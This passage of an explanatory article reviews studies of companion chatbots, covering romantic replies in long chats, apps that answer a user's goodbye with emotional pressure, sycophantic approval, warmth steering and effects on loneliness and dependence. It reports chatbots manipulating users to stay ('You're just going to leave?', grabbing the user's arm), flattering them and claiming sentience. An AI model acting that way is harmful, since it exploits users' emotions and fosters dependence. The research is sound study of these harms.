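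The sample also leaves out people who flirted with a chatbot, lost interest and came to no harm. In logs from Microsoft's Zo, which researchers did not select for harm, people who treated the chatbot as a girlfriend had the longest sessions. This makes the link between romance and long chats more credible, but it doesn't show which caused which. In the delusional-spirals logs, some of the romance may have started with the user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

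Training on these logs could make a chatbot more romantic even if romance doesn't keep people talking. A reward model trained on them to predict how many messages remain would probably score declarations of love highly, because they occur in long conversations. A chatbot trained on those scores would then declare its love more often. This scenario is hypothetical and doesn't explain the logs themselves. OpenAI's accounts of how it trained GPT-4o mention a reward for thumbs-ups but none for long chats.

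### Answering a goodbye with a hook

It is easier to tell whether a chatbot's reply kept a user talking when it follows a goodbye, because the user has just said that the chat is over. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 23 percent of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and in about 12 percent with the wellness app Flourish. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

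To see how companion apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user and exchange four messages with a companion. They then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times in each of six apps and judged whether the reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
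| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, the average is 31 percent. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might say without meaning to manipulate. Others are harder to defend, such as one in which the character describes grabbing the user's arm.

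The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4 and then send a goodbye. Each person randomly received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies, or a neutral one, in an exchange from an imaginary app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale.

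| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the polite farewell did. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, a ratio that is so large because people sent almost no messages after a polite farewell. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. That reply also practically required an answer, because people had to ask to hear the "one more thing."

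In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" reply were more curious than those who got a polite farewell. Both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally, so expected enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. The reply kept people talking as effectively after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. With the other replies, anger accounted for some of the extra messages.

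The researchers also read 250 of the chats in which people wrote back. In 75 percent of them, the person said again that they were leaving. In 43 percent, the person answered politely. One told the bot, "You take care of yourself too".

These results partly support the argument by XiaoIce's designers that measuring use over months penalizes tricks that prolong a single chat. Needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to quit, but the "one more thing" reply, which prolonged chats the most, did not. A reward that combined chat length with retention might therefore eliminate the neediest replies but keep the "one more thing" reply. The evidence for this is limited because people were reacting to a single message from an app they had never used, and they might soon find such a message irritating if it came at the end of every chat.

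### Where do the clingy goodbyes come from?

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the manipulative replies came from optimizing the models, from developers' instructions or from a side effect of fine-tuning. Flourish, a well-being app run as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The other five apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so commercial pressure may have played a part, but the differences between the apps aren't enough to identify the cause.

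However, Chai had the lowest rate of those five, even though its developers had reported rewarding replies that kept users talking. They may have changed their methods between that 2023 work and the audit. Still, if such a reward were the main cause of clingy goodbyes, Chai would likely have many of them.

A chatbot may respond possessively to a goodbye for reasons other than an engagement reward. Character.ai offers millions of characters that its users created, and some users may have wanted a possessive one. A language model can also learn from fiction to talk like a jealous lover. Developers could test these explanations by training the same chatbot with and without a reward for continued conversation, giving both versions the same characters, and comparing how they answer a goodbye.

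### Flattery and the wish to return

Williams and colleagues had to instruct their simulated users to want validation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real people prefer a chatbot that takes their side. In the study, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version approved of whatever the person had done, and the other disapproved.

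People who talked to the approving bot were more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. They also trusted the bot more, rated its replies 9 percent higher for quality, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict, read a reply that either approved or disapproved, and wrote to the other person. Half of those who read an approving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who read a disapproving one. In one of these experiments, the researchers also varied the tone. A warm, informal style did not reliably change whether people wanted to return, so the approval itself seems to have attracted them.

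If people act on these intentions, rewarding a chatbot for return visits would favor taking the user's side even when that damages the user's relationships. But the researchers only asked participants about their intentions, immediately after one conversation, and did not measure whether anyone came back.

The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report instructing the disapproving bot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some people may just have wanted to avoid being condemned again. The experiments had no neutral bot, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. A tactful bot that asked how the other person felt might have appealed to people just as much without making them less willing to apologize.

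### Liking a chatbot less but wanting it more

Warmth made more difference in a four-week trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults chat with one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The versions differed in how strongly they sought a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had experiences and showing interest in the user.

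The researchers controlled the bot's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. They multiplied the list by a value from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and 0 left the model unchanged. This let them vary the warmth in measured steps, and users could not easily override it by asking the bot to behave differently.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking bots 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people grew tired of the relationship-seeking bots and came to like the others more than they had at first. They found both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

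Attachment developed differently. People who had talked to relationship-seeking bots felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as continued "wanting" despite declining "liking", a pattern psychologists also associate with addiction.

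A chatbot trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people will like warmth after a month. Rewarding return visits might not fix this, because people could return out of attachment even after they enjoyed the conversations less. The trial couldn't test whether they would, because the researchers set when participants chatted. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the bot.

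Ratings and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, so a reward based on either would probably not push a chatbot to extreme warmth. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their Llama model at a setting of 0.28.

### Loneliness and dependence

Keeping people talking would be less worrying if it made them less lonely, and some experiments suggest that it can. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, and they attribute much of the effect to people feeling heard. They ran experiments because earlier studies had mostly interviewed people who already used companion apps, who may differ from everyone else.

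*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, describes a study in which AI companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion every day helped less than texting a randomly assigned person. That comparison may have favored the human partners, because participants had met them briefly beforehand.

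It is less clear whether the benefits last. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible improvement in psychosocial health after four weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of chatbots for companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Among the 439 people who completed its follow-up survey, those who had used chatbots for companionship tended to continue. But this was a survey, so some may have turned to a chatbot because they were already losing touch with friends.

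In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. At the end of the trial, those who had spent more time on it each day were lonelier, socialized less, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and showed more signs of compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for how people had scored at the beginning.

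The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to a type of topic, but participants decided how long to chat. Some may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were lonely that month. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the drop.

The randomized comparison was more favorable to an engaging design. People whose ChatGPT had an expressive, emotionally engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, and those who used text for 4.4 minutes. A company that judged the two versions by time spent would choose the voice. People with the engaging voice were also slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT.

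This advantage shrank with heavier use. The comparison also controls for time spent, which the voice itself increased, so it doesn't measure the voice's full effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever increases engagement makes people lonelier.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked for similar patterns outside the trial. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence.

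In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 27.7, so a reward for total minutes would give that user about as much weight as five average participants.
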